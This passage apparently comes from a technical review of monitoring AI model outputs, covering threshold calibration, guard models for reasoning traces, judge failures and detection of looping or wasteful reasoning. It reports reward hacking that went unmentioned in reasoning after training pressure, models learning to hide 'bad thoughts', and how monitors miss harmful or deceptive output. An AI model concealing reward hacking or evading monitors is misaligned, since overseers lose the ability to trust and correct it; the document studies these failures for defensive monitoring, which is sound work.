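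A threshold calibrated on one set of runs can miss its target false alarm rate on another. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) calibrated monitors that predict failure in AI agents on 718 successful runs, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. On 718 other successful runs from the same benchmark, all six versions of the monitor had false alarm rates between 10.8% and 13.1%. Sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points here, and the six versions used the same runs, so chance could explain most of the excess.

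### The single threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues compared four monitors that used the same scores. Two each had a single threshold, one calibrated to meet the target on average and the other calibrated with the stricter variant. The other two used the e-process from *E-valuator*, one with Ville's threshold and one with a threshold calibrated on safe outputs.

They tested on three datasets. The first was MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where an output counted as unsafe if its final answer was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to check mathematics scored each step. The second was FineHarm, which they scored with the Streaming Content Monitor that Li and colleagues had trained on that dataset. The third contains conversations between Anthropic's red team and a model, and Llama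 Guard scored these conversations after each turn.

| Data | False alarm rate | Recall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Within target, except Ville's threshold on Mistral at targets of 5% and 10% | Stricter single threshold about equal to calibrated e-process | Single thresholds about halfway through, e-processes later |
| FineHarm | Within target | Close to 100%, single thresholds highest | Single thresholds earlier |
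| Anthropic red-teaming | Within target | Below 80%, calibrated e-process highest | Single thresholds earlier |

A single threshold probably did so well because each score is already based on the whole prefix, so adding up scores counts much of the same evidence again. The e-process also requires estimating a ratio for every step from limited data, while the simpler method requires only one threshold. One very bad score is enough to cross a fixed threshold, but in an e-process, bad scores may first have to offset earlier good ones. The advantage in delay may be smaller than it looks, because Schirmer and colleagues, like Itkin, averaged delay over caught outputs only.

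In Sadhuka and colleagues' own tests, the e-process clearly outperformed a calibrated single threshold. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a false alarm target of 40%, the e-process caught 78% of failed runs and the single threshold caught 36%. The single threshold's actual false alarm rate was only 12%, less than a third of the target. This is likely because a judge model wrote each score as a probability in text. Judges tend to repeat a few round numbers, so moving to the next available threshold may have pushed the false alarm rate over 40%. The single threshold looks like the better default when scores are finely graded and cover the whole prefix, though a sequential test may be worth the extra effort when scores are coarse.

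The choice of score mattered more than the choice of rule. Llama Guard's recall on the red-teaming conversations levelled off below 80% with all four monitors. The result on FineHarm was near-perfect, and Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap to training, since Llama Guard was not trained for this online task. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as how they were labelled and whether a conversation has several turns, so training may not explain the whole gap. The score also mattered in a test on MATH with Mistral, in which nothing else changed. At a false alarm target of about 30%, the Qwen checker gave a recall above 90%, while the generating model's own token probabilities gave about 50%.

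Calibration limits false alarms but can't make a weak score more informative. Gao reports a probe with an AUC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 cases with unsafe behaviour at a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms. An operator who worries more about misses can apply the same formula to unsafe calibration outputs and limit the miss rate instead. Schirmer and colleagues did this on MATH and kept misses within the target, but low miss rates brought high false alarm rates.

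### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that calibration outputs and live outputs are exchangeable, which roughly means that no one could tell them apart if they were shuffled together. A new kind of user, a new topic, an update to the monitored model or an attacker who adapts to the monitor can break this assumption.

A change in output length is enough to change the false alarm rate. Suppose an operator calibrates for a 1% false alarm rate on outputs of ten windows, and users then start asking for outputs of 100 windows. If errors are independent across windows, the rate rises to 9.6%, although the monitor is no worse at judging any single window. The rate is also higher than intended if the operator calibrates on single responses but measures false alarms over whole conversations.

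Gao found a failure of this kind in tests of an AI agent exposed to malicious instructions. Thresholds calibrated for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on new tasks. Gao calculated that a rate of 18.7% or more would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so chance is an unlikely explanation. False alarm rates can also differ widely between groups, even when the overall rate is low. When calibrated for a 5% rate, a text-based monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks involving the chat service Slack, though these figures come from just two false alarms.

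Mislabelled calibration data can make a monitor miss harmful outputs. With 99 safe outputs and a 1% target for false alarms, the most suspicious output determines the threshold. If that output is a harmful one mislabelled as safe, the threshold becomes so lenient that the monitor misses every harmful output less suspicious than that one. The false alarm rate stays within its target, so only a check on known harmful outputs would reveal the problem.

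An operator can watch for drift without labels by tracking the distribution of live scores. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends applying change detection to the monitor's calibration scores. When this detects a lasting change, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantee and recalibrate on newly labelled outputs.

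## Finding harmful content in reasoning traces

A threshold calibrated on answers may not work for reasoning traces, which differ in length and content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *ReasoningShield* that traces can run past 3,000 tokens, while responses in ordinary safety test sets stay under about 500. Traces also contain more words such as "wait", "however" and "but", because the model tries out ideas and drops some. A trace can describe a harmful method in one paragraph and reject it in the next, or name a danger only to explain why the model should refuse.

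The meaning of a sentence in a reasoning trace can depend on what follows it. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution", which is a real warning if the model then refuses but an empty disclaimer if it goes on to give instructions. A monitor that has only the trace up to that sentence cannot distinguish the two cases.

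The trace and the answer can also disagree. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in seven reasoning models and found a safe-looking trace before a harmful answer in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the data. Some of these cases are probably labelling errors, because WildGuard labelled both and is less reliable on traces than on answers. In one mild example, the model planned to suggest harmless prank calls, then proposed pretending to be a stranded hiker, and WildGuard classified that answer as harmful.

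### Why developers leave traces unfiltered

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains why a developer might not train a model to keep its traces clean. OpenAI's earlier research had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. It therefore put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of these two open models, so that other developers could monitor it. As a result, the traces can contain false statements and language that goes against OpenAI's safety policies. The card warns developers not to show the traces to users without first filtering, moderating or summarising them.

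The content a trace monitor should flag depends on who can read the trace. If users can see it, dangerous instructions in the trace do harm even when the model refuses in its final answer. If the trace is hidden, it matters mainly as a sign of what the model will do next, so the monitor should not flag ideas the model rejects. A detector built for visible traces would therefore raise needless alarms on hidden ones.

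### Guard models on traces

Li, Wang and colleagues tested existing moderation tools on reasoning traces. They collected 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial reasoning models, about half of them unsafe, and had three experts label each one. They report scores for six tools on three of the models. F1 was lower on traces than on answers in all 18 comparisons, by 0.2 to 35.2 points.

Llama Guard 4's F1 score, for example, fell from 45.3 on Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers to 23.0 on the model's reasoning traces. If at least half of its flags were right, its recall fell from between 29% and 41% to about 14%. The scores on answers were already poor. Flagging everything would give an F1 of about 67 on a balanced set, and only one of the 36 scores was higher.

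The team then trained its own guard, also called ReasoningShield, in versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The guard writes a short analysis of the steps in a trace before giving its verdict. Its training set has 7,000 traces from four open models, each paired with its prompt. Three judge models labelled the traces, and humans settled the cases where all three disagreed. The team first trained the guard on about 4,000 traces on which the judges were unanimous, then used about 3,000 disputed ones to train it to prefer an analysis with the right label over one with the wrong label.

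The test set has 2,200 traces, all labelled by people. Four of the eight models that wrote them are the open models from the training set, and the other four are commercial models that were not in it. The table gives average F1 scores. MD-Judge is another guard model trained on answers.

| Monitor | Traces from open models | Traces from commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.2 | 33.7 |
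| WildGuard | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| MD-Judge | 80.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3's instructions | 76.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o, instructions written for traces | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instructions written for traces | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| ReasoningShield, 3 billion parameters | 91.8 | 81.4 |

ReasoningShield is far ahead of the guards trained on answers, but much of its lead over general judge models comes from the instructions those models are given. With Llama Guard 3's instructions, GPT-4o trails it by 16 points on traces from both open and commercial models. With instructions written for traces, GPT-4o trails by 4 points on open models and about 1 on commercial ones, and Qwen2.5-72B scores slightly higher than ReasoningShield on the commercial ones. But the new instructions lowered Gemma 3's score from 81.6 to 73.7 on open models and from 74.4 to 51.3 on commercial ones.

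Part of the gap probably comes from disagreement about what counts as unsafe. The labels include a middle level, "potentially harmful", for traces that hint at a method without giving usable details, which is scored as unsafe. A guard with a more lenient policy loses points on those traces even if it correctly identifies their content.

ReasoningShield's main advantage is therefore its size. The 1-billion-parameter version runs ten times faster than Qwen2.5-72B and needs 2.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 135. In a separate check, reviewers found that the 3-billion-parameter version identified the right evidence in 89% of 120 risky traces. It found no risk in any of 80 safe traces, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%.

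### Labelling every sentence

ReasoningShield gives one label to a whole trace. HarmThoughts has a label for each sentence, which describes what the sentence contributes to a harmful result. Kakkar and colleagues took 1,018 traces from ReasoningShield's training data, all labelled harmful or partly harmful, and divided them into 56,931 sentences. Their 16 behaviours fall into six groups:

| Group | Behaviours | Share of sentences |
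|---|---|---|
| Disabling safety | Overriding a refusal, recasting the request as acceptable, adding a disclaimer to harmful content | 2.9% |
| Enabling compliance | Assuming a benign motive, adopting a persona | 2.1% |
| Executing harm | Dividing up the task, supplying technical knowledge, checking its accuracy, working around obstacles | 60.5% |
| Concealing harm | Explaining how to avoid detection | 3.5% |
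| Preserving safety | Noting a risk, proposing a safer alternative, citing a law or rule | 8.5% |
| Neutral | Examining the user's intent, weighing ethics, filler | 22.6% |

Eight people labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces, with good agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set for $22.38, using the human labels as examples. Kakkar and colleagues checked Sonnet's labels by showing that each behaviour was about as common in them as in the human labels. This check is weak because a model can get the proportions right and still mislabel many sentences.

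The team scored detectors by macro F1, the F1 score averaged over all 16 behaviours. The best model without special training, Gemini 2.5 Pro with examples in its prompt, reached 0.56. A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.64 after fine-tuning on the dataset. Linear probes reached 0.46 to 0.50, but over 0.85 when they only had to separate harmful sentences from the rest.

The design of the test partly explains the low scores on 16 behaviours. Macro F1 weights every behaviour equally, so overriding a refusal (296 sentences) counts as much as supplying technical knowledge (22,310 sentences). The detectors also judged each sentence alone, whereas Sonnet had read the whole trace, so the detectors could only guess whether a warning was real or an empty disclaimer. The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it was trained on Sonnet's labels and then tested against them.

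The binary result is more relevant to an operator who only wants to stop harmful traces. However, HarmThoughts contains no safe traces, so it cannot be used to measure how often a detector would flag a trace that discusses harm in order to refuse.

The dataset also shows that a monitor may get little warning before a model begins executing harm. In about 70% of the traces that reached this stage, the five preceding sentences contained no resistance to the request, disabling of a safeguard or justification for complying. A monitor that relies on seeing the model reason its way out of a refusal would miss most of these transitions, at least in the four open models that wrote the traces.

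Any judge that has to read harmful text may fail to return a usable label. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no usable label for 34% of the sentences when its prompt contained examples. Kakkar and colleagues note that such failures often occur because the judge refuses to process harmful text. An operator has to decide in advance whether a missing label counts as an alarm.

### How much of a trace to read

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested whether probes run over the prompt and the reasoning trace could predict that the coming answer would be harmful. A probe that used only the latest token had an average AUC of 0.72, and its score was unstable, moving by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Probes that kept the strongest activations so far had an average AUC of 0.925.

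Judge models that read the trace as text reached AUCs between 0.66 and 0.88. The comparison favours the probes because the judges did not see the user's prompt, and because many of the probes were trained on labels from WildGuard, which also supplied the test labels. When the trace and answer disagreed, the probes caught only about 40% at a false alarm rate of 5%.

The team then measured how prediction improves as the probe reads more of the trace, for harmful answers and for wrong answers to mathematics problems:

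| | By share of the trace read | By number of tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Improves gradually towards the end | Levels off after roughly 1,000 tokens |
| Wrong answers in mathematics | Close to its best after about 5% | Still improving at 4,000 tokens |

The order reverses because the mathematics traces vary sixfold in length, so a fixed number of tokens can be most of one trace and a small part of another. A live monitor can count tokens but cannot calculate what share of the trace it has read, because the final length is not yet known, so operators can act only on the right-hand column.

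The curve may level off because many traces have ended, so it doesn't show that a monitor for harm needs only the first 1,000 tokens. Traces about harmful requests are often not much longer than that. Those in HarmThoughts average 56 sentences, probably a little over 1,000 tokens. The most useful signals for predicting harm also came from the end of the trace, such as the probe's last score and how it compared with the highest one. OpenAI reports an average of about 20,000 tokens for its smaller gpt-oss model on competition mathematics, and the first 1,000 would be only 5% of a trace that long.

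A monitor looking for harmful content in the trace itself has to read the whole trace. A window of about 1,000 tokens is a reasonable size for one reading, and the monitor should carry forward what it has found. Small windows limit how much the surrounding text dilutes a harmful passage, but they can also separate a dangerous idea from the sentence that rejects it. When the trace is hidden, the monitor can avoid this by waiting until the trace ends before judging it, since the user has not yet seen any of the answer.

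The ReasoningShield tests give some support both to reading traces in windows and to reading them whole. Older guards improved when they read traces window by window, and the best reached an F1 of 85.3. ReasoningShield scored 92.5 in the same comparison with less compute, and 89.7 on traces of about 10,000 tokens. A guard trained on traces can apparently read several thousand tokens at once without losing much accuracy, though this may not hold for the far longer traces of current models. None of these detectors checks for loops or wasted reasoning, which can occur in traces whose content is harmless.

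### When the judge misses evidence it has

A monitor can reach the wrong verdict even when it has everything it needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using a task about security flaws in code. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek analysed pieces of code, and a jury of three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, judged each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer.

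On 59 held-out analyses, the jury's verdict matched the human label 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. The jury did no better than that rule, but the difference is only about six cases, so it was not clearly worse. Across analyses by three models, the jury was far too lenient, recognising only 4 of 34 incorrect ones.

In one case, the jury unanimously accepted the model's plausible but false claim that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The program reserves enough memory because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

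The inputs contained usable evidence, since a second human expert who received the same material agreed moderately with the original labels (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The jury's kappa with either expert was about 0.15. When stricter instructions required the jury to quote code for each condition of a flaw, it rated almost no analysis correct, so its errors mostly changed from accepting incorrect analyses to rejecting correct ones.

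Judging a technical argument is harder than noticing instructions for a crime, and newer models would probably do better, as Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The result applies most directly to harm that takes expertise to recognise, such as a subtle flaw in code that a model presents as safe.

A monitor can also succeed without needing the reasoning trace. In another experiment by the same team, a prompt falsely stated that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and GPT-5.4 had to judge whether this had swayed the monitored model. It was right in all 22 cases, but so was a simple rule that looked only at the final answer. An operator has to run the monitor both with and without the trace to find out whether the trace helps.

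### When the text contains no evidence

Improving the judge doesn't help if good and bad behaviour produce the same text. *The Oversight Gap* tests this with an assistant that tells a customer a personal detail, such as a delivery address. In half the cases, the detail belongs to another customer. For each case, a program draws two values from the same list and decides at random which one is the customer's own, so leaks and correct replies look exactly alike.

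The paper uses a standard result to give the best score that any monitor can reach from one transcript:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of acceptable outputs that the monitor passes. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much transcripts with a leak differ from those without one. It is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if no transcript could belong to both. At a TV of 0.4, the best possible judge has a balanced accuracy of 70%. In the leak test, TV is 0, so no judge can do better than the 50% expected from guessing.

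Monitors that read a single transcript scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length from 2 to 64 turns. (The losses on long sessions described earlier came from monitors that also saw a second run.) Extra text could not help, because none of it showed whose address it was. On short exchanges, the average scores depended on what else the monitor received:

| What the monitor has | Balanced accuracy |
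|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% |
| One transcript, with instructions to imagine a second run and compare | 50.4% |
| Two actual runs, with the other customer's data changed in the second | 65.8% |
| Two actual runs and a rule for comparing them | 90.0% |

The same paper also describes a case in which judges overlooked evidence. When the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, a 20-line program caught every leak, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to check whether the value suited the field raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. It made no difference when leaks and correct replies looked alike. If a more specific instruction improves a monitor, the evidence must have been in the text, but a lack of improvement may mean that the evidence is missing or that the instruction pointed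 to the wrong thing.

These transcripts were not reasoning traces, but a trace can also lack the evidence needed to tell an honest failure from a deliberate one. Li, Ma and colleagues point out that a provider's summary of a trace may also omit hesitations and corrections that a monitor would need.

Training can also remove evidence from reasoning traces. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which pressure on the written reasoning changed what the model disclosed about reward hacking. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that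 the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

A monitor that relied on such mentions could have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the start of that run and 63.6% at the end. The solutions still showed signs of hacking, so a monitor that read them together with the trace could have caught some of the hacks that the trace didn't mention.

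## Detecting output that wastes computing power

A reasoning trace can contain only harmless sentences and still run for tens of thousands of tokens on a question that needed a few hundred. A monitor can't detect this waste from any single passage, because the harm is the total amount of computation. It also needs to detect the waste while the model is still generating, because by the end of the response the model has already used the computing power. Timing matters less for harmful content such as dangerous instructions, since a filter can wait for the complete response and still keep it from the user.

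### What an output costs

The cost of serving a request is roughly

cost = c_in · P + c_out · (R + A)

where P, R and A are the numbers of tokens in the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer, and c_in and c_out are the costs per input and output token. Output costs more because the model writes one token at a time, whereas it can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, cite OpenAI's prices for its o3 model at the time, which were $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with a 500-token prompt, a 20,000-token trace and a 500-token answer costs 82.5 cents, of which the trace accounts for 80. With a trace of 2,000 tokens, the same request costs 10.5 cents.

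The formula is approximate. Each new token takes slightly more computation than the last because the model attends to all the text before it. A long response also occupies memory that other requests could use.

### Four reasons for a long output

| Type | What the model writes | What an early stop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | The same sentences or digits over and over | Nothing |
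| Circular reasoning | The same doubts and attempts in new words | Usually nothing |
| Needless work | Further checks and alternatives after it has the answer | Sometimes a useful correction |
| Honest work on a hard problem | New calculations and approaches | Possibly the answer |

Length alone cannot show whether a model is repeating itself or trying different strategies. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) searched long traces on research-level mathematics for repeated phrases and found loops in 1.0% of responses from DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.9% from GLM 5.1 and none from Kimi K2.6. Nearly all of the traces' length came from the models trying different strategies.

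Needless work is common in traces on easier problems. *DyCon* (2026) recorded where the correct answer first appeared in a trace. The median was 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for a small Qwen3 model. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures the same thing more carefully. It cuts a finished trace at every step, has the model answer several times from each cut, and counts everything after the earliest cut with the highest accuracy as excess. Both methods need the correct answer and a finished trace, so they can measure waste only after the model has finished.

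*Know When to Stop* (2026) suggests comparing traces on the same problem, since a hard problem justifies a long response, but a response that is unusually long among many attempts is a sign that something went wrong. A developer can do this in training, with 32 attempts per problem, but a live monitor normally has only one attempt to examine.

*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar types: direct answers, effective reflection, excessive reflection and persistent looping. Its classifier mainly tracks how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own output. Across five models, the classifier reached an average micro-F1 of 89.8%, which equals plain accuracy when each example has one label. But one of its three inputs is the length of the output so far, and the definition of persistent looping includes failing to finish within the token budget,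 so some of that accuracy may come from length.

### Length caps and what they cut off

The simplest control is a cap on the number of output tokens. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) point out that a response under a cap can be right, wrong or unfinished, and give an example of each from Qwen3-8B's attempts to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The first attempt gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. The second made an arithmetic mistake and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was testing small primes one by one and had reached 43 when it hit the cap of 4,096 tokens, with eleven primes left to test, ending with 97.

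At a much higher cap, most of the output that gets cut off is wasted. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven small open reasoning models up to 32,000 tokens for each of several thousand coding tasks. Of the traces that used up the whole budget without reaching an answer, 94% contained a loop. But 22% of the traces that used more than half the budget had no loop, and neither did 99% of those that passed 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer.

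Two features of the test probably exaggerate this contrast. The loop detector starts from the last 64 characters of a trace, so it misses any loop that the model escaped before answering. The models also chose the most probable next token every time, which makes loops more common. Xie and colleagues found that 73% of the chunks a 7-billion-parameter model wrote on hard science questions were repeats under that setting, compared with 25% when the model sampled with some randomness, as live services usually do.

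A cap does less harm if the model can still answer after reaching it. When a trace reached a set budget, Twist and colleagues inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model answered from the reasoning it had done so far. A moderate budget raised the accuracy of NVIDIA's CodeReason-7B by almost 20 percentage points. For Llama-R1-8B, the best budget cut the average output from about 15,000 tokens to 7,900, and the tokens used per correct answer from about 300,000 to 61,000. These are best cases, because the team picked each budget after seeing the results. The best budget also varied widely. One model did best with no reasoning, while the larger Qwen models often kept improving on hard problems as the budget grew.

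Asking the model to be brief is less reliable. An instruction to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens substantially reduced overruns in only one of the seven models, from 36% of traces to 22%.

### Repetition checks

Detecting verbatim repetition doesn't require a language model. The detector that Twist and colleagues used finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the trace's last 64 characters and takes the distance between the two as the length of one cycle. It then follows the pattern backwards until the repetition stops. It reports a loop if the repeated stretch covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. These minimums keep it from flagging a repeated phrase, but legitimate output can also repeat, such as a recurring decimal in a long division.

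A check for repeated wording misses loops that change a few words in each cycle, so Xie and colleagues compared meanings instead. They split traces at blank lines, turned each chunk into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and marked a chunk as a repeat if its embedding was almost identical to an earlier one. A trace of 200 chunks needs up to 19,900 comparisons, which they considered too slow for live use. They therefore used the repeat labels to train a linear probe that reads the monitored model's activations at the end of each chunk. When the probe flags two chunks in a row, the system cuts the trace there and prompts the model to finish within a fixed budget.

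With some randomness in sampling, this shortened outputs by 1% to 27%, depending on the model and the test, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. The savings were larger, 25% to 57%, when the models always chose the most probable token. Xie and colleagues argue that a model rarely escapes once repetition sets in, but their figures support this mainly for models that always choose the most probable token. With random sampling, only 14% of the chunks that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote after repetition set in on competition mathematics were repeats. Stopping a model at the first sign of repetition can therefore cut off reasoning that was about to recover.

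Forcing a model not to repeat itself works poorly. A frequency penalty makes a token less likely the more often it has appeared, but mathematical reasoning has to reuse symbols. The penalty reduced the same model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 90.8% to 43.8%.

### Judges that read the trace

A judge model might recognise waste that a string comparison misses, but only if the text it reads shows signs of that waste. In a February 2026 test, GPT-4o read only the first 2,000 tokens of each response and flagged 1.3% of deliberately prolonged outputs and 1.1% of outputs for ordinary competition problems, so a flag was almost no evidence that an output had been prolonged. The first 2,000 tokens of a needlessly long response can look just like the start of a normal one.

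Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, have a judge follow the trace instead. Their monitor divides it at blank lines, or after 512 tokens if no blank line comes first. For each new segment, the judge receives the problem, all the earlier segments and the new one. It reports whether the new segment contains an error, quotes the faulty passage and assigns one of six categories:

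- misinterpretation of the task
- logical fallacy
- calculation error
- reasoning loop
- goal deviation, where the trace drifts away from the question
- premature conclusion, where it gives an answer without supporting steps

The instructions tell the judge not to flag guesses and open questions, which are a normal part of reasoning. The system stops the model at the first error.

With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the monitor found the first faulty segment in 92% of 600 faulty traces. It wrongly flagged 2.1% of correct traces in one test set and 5.8% in another. The team then ran it live on two kinds of input meant to waste computation, one causing overlong reasoning and the other causing loops. The table gives the average number of tokens the monitored model wrote.

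| Monitored model | Input | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Overlong reasoning | 939 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Loops | 8,192 | 52 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Overlong reasoning | 8,249 | 16 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Loops | 5,828 | 203 |

The savings are impressive, but the monitor can hardly have detected waste in an output of 16 tokens, so it must have flagged something else in the opening. Human annotators classified 76.5% of the first errors in overlong traces as misinterpretations, and even in looping traces the share was 31%. The monitor thus seems to work because these inputs also made the models reason badly from the start. A trace that is correct at every step but far too long contains none of the six errors, unless the judge classifies the excess as a loop or a deviation.

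Reasoning models often make a mistake and correct it a few lines later, so stopping at the first error can also cut off a response that the model would have corrected. A user whose request triggers the monitor gets no answer, and a token count does not include that harm.

Wang and colleagues report the monitor's own cost only as time. Because the judge runs alongside the model, the delay is small. On school mathematics problems, responses took 14% less time with the monitor than without it, probably because it stopped some of them early. The computation is another matter, since the judge rereads the whole history at each step. For a trace of 20,000 tokens in segments of 500, the judge makes 40 calls and reads

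500 + 1,000 + … + 20,000 = 410,000 tokens

of trace. If the judge costs as much per token as the monitored model, and input costs a quarter as much as output, this reading costs about five times as much as writing the trace. Splitting at blank lines produces shorter segments and more calls, which makes it worse. A smaller judge or one that stores its earlier computation would cost much less. But the bill is highest for long, honest traces, where the monitor saves nothing.

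### Early warning from hidden states

A probe can avoid most of that computation by using hidden states (activations) that the monitored model has already computed. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Circular Reasoning* whether hidden states change before the text visibly repeats. They wrote 700 problems likely to cause loops, such as long square roots, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Some models got stuck repeating digits, and others repeating statements.

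To follow a statement loop as it formed, the team averaged the hidden states over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. In normal reasoning, the trace moved among many clusters. Before a loop, it began to cycle through the same few, so the meaning was already repeating while the wording still varied. This phase typically began after the model got stuck, and it contained many sentences starting with "But" or "Wait". Once the text itself repeated, the model's attention to its most recent words made the same continuation increasingly likely.

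The warning system scores each sentence with a linear classifier trained to tell looping text from normal text. It feeds the scores into CUSUM, the running sum described earlier, whose reference value is the average score of traces that do not loop. The system raises an alarm only if the sum stays above its threshold for several sentences in a row.

The team tested eight models, each on at least 50 looping and 50 normal traces:

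| | Alarm after several sentences | Alarm at once |
|---|---|---|
| Loops detected before the text repeats | 64% to 76% | 72% to 86% |
| False alarms on normal traces | 24% to 34% | 40% to 62% |
| Average lead time | 1,306 to 1,872 tokens | 1,469 to 2,273 tokens |

The result supports the claim that loops have detectable precursors, but the alarm is far too unreliable to justify stopping a response. If 1% of traces loop, and the monitor detects 74% of those and raises a false alarm on 28% of the rest, only about one alarm in 38 is correct. The false alarm rate might be lower on everyday requests, because even the normal traces in this test came from problems chosen to cause loops. But loops would be rarer too. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% of these problems and on none of those from two standard tests. Duan and colleagues designed the alarm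 only for statement loops, so it does not cover repeated digits.

Token probabilities are another signal that takes little computation to monitor, but they are ambiguous. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) note in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* that when the next token has a very high probability, the model may be making steady progress or may be stuck in a loop. Their monitor combined this signal with repetition measures over windows of 64 tokens. After an alarm, it returned the model to an earlier point and had it continue differently. These repairs used more computation than they saved on both tests reported here. On one mathematics test, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4% with 5% more tokens. On a harder test, accuracy did not improve with 2% more tokens.

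### Training the model to show its working answer

Needless work is the hardest type of waste to detect from outside, because a monitor can't easily tell when the model has its answer. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, changed the monitored model so that it reveals this. They cut existing traces at each step, made the model answer immediately, and inserted these working answers into the trace wherever they changed. After fine-tuning on the edited traces, the model marks each new working answer and then writes a second marker to continue or stop. An outside system can also insert the stop marker.

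A second model, which had 8 billion parameters and did no reasoning of its own, learned when to insert it. On competition mathematics, this monitor had to stop the reasoning as soon as the correct answer appeared, or as early as possible in a trace that never reached one. When the monitor read the full trace, it learned to stop the reasoning shortly before the reasoning model would have stopped anyway, and it did poorly on traces that never reached the correct answer. It did better when it saw only the sequence of working answers and the number of lines between them, removing up to 50% of the wasted tokens.

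That percentage is a share of the tokens that a perfect monitor could have saved. If 60% of a trace comes after the first correct answer, removing half of that part shortens the trace by 30%. The training did not harm the monitored model, and Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 competition problems rose from 62.5% to 69.2%. Stopping early seems fairly safe on such problems, since the models abandoned a correct working answer in fewer than 3% of traces.

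The method requires a short answer that the model can restate and an operator who can fine-tune the model. The monitor makes a decision only when the working answer changes, so a model that loops without changing its answer would never trigger one. Cui and colleagues address needless work, but an operator would still need a cap or a repetition check for loops.

### How much a monitor can save

Suppose wasteful outputs would each run to L tokens. A monitor catches a share r of them, its recall, and stops each one after w tokens. The average length is then

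r · w + (1 − r) · L

Without the monitor it would be L. The difference is r(L − w), and dividing by L gives the share of tokens saved:

r(1 − w/L)

With w = 2,000 and L = 20,000, this is 0.9r. The table shows the result for other values, with L still at 20,000. The last row uses the recall of the GPT-4o judge.

| Recall | Stop after 2,000 tokens | Stop after 10,000 tokens | Stop after 18,000 tokens |
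|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 45% | 9% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.65% | 0.13% |

A monitor's savings depend on its recall multiplied by how early it decides, so either low recall or a late decision keeps them small. A monitor with 90% recall that needs 18,000 tokens to decide saves only 9%. The GPT-4o judge decides early but saves only about 1% because its recall is low.

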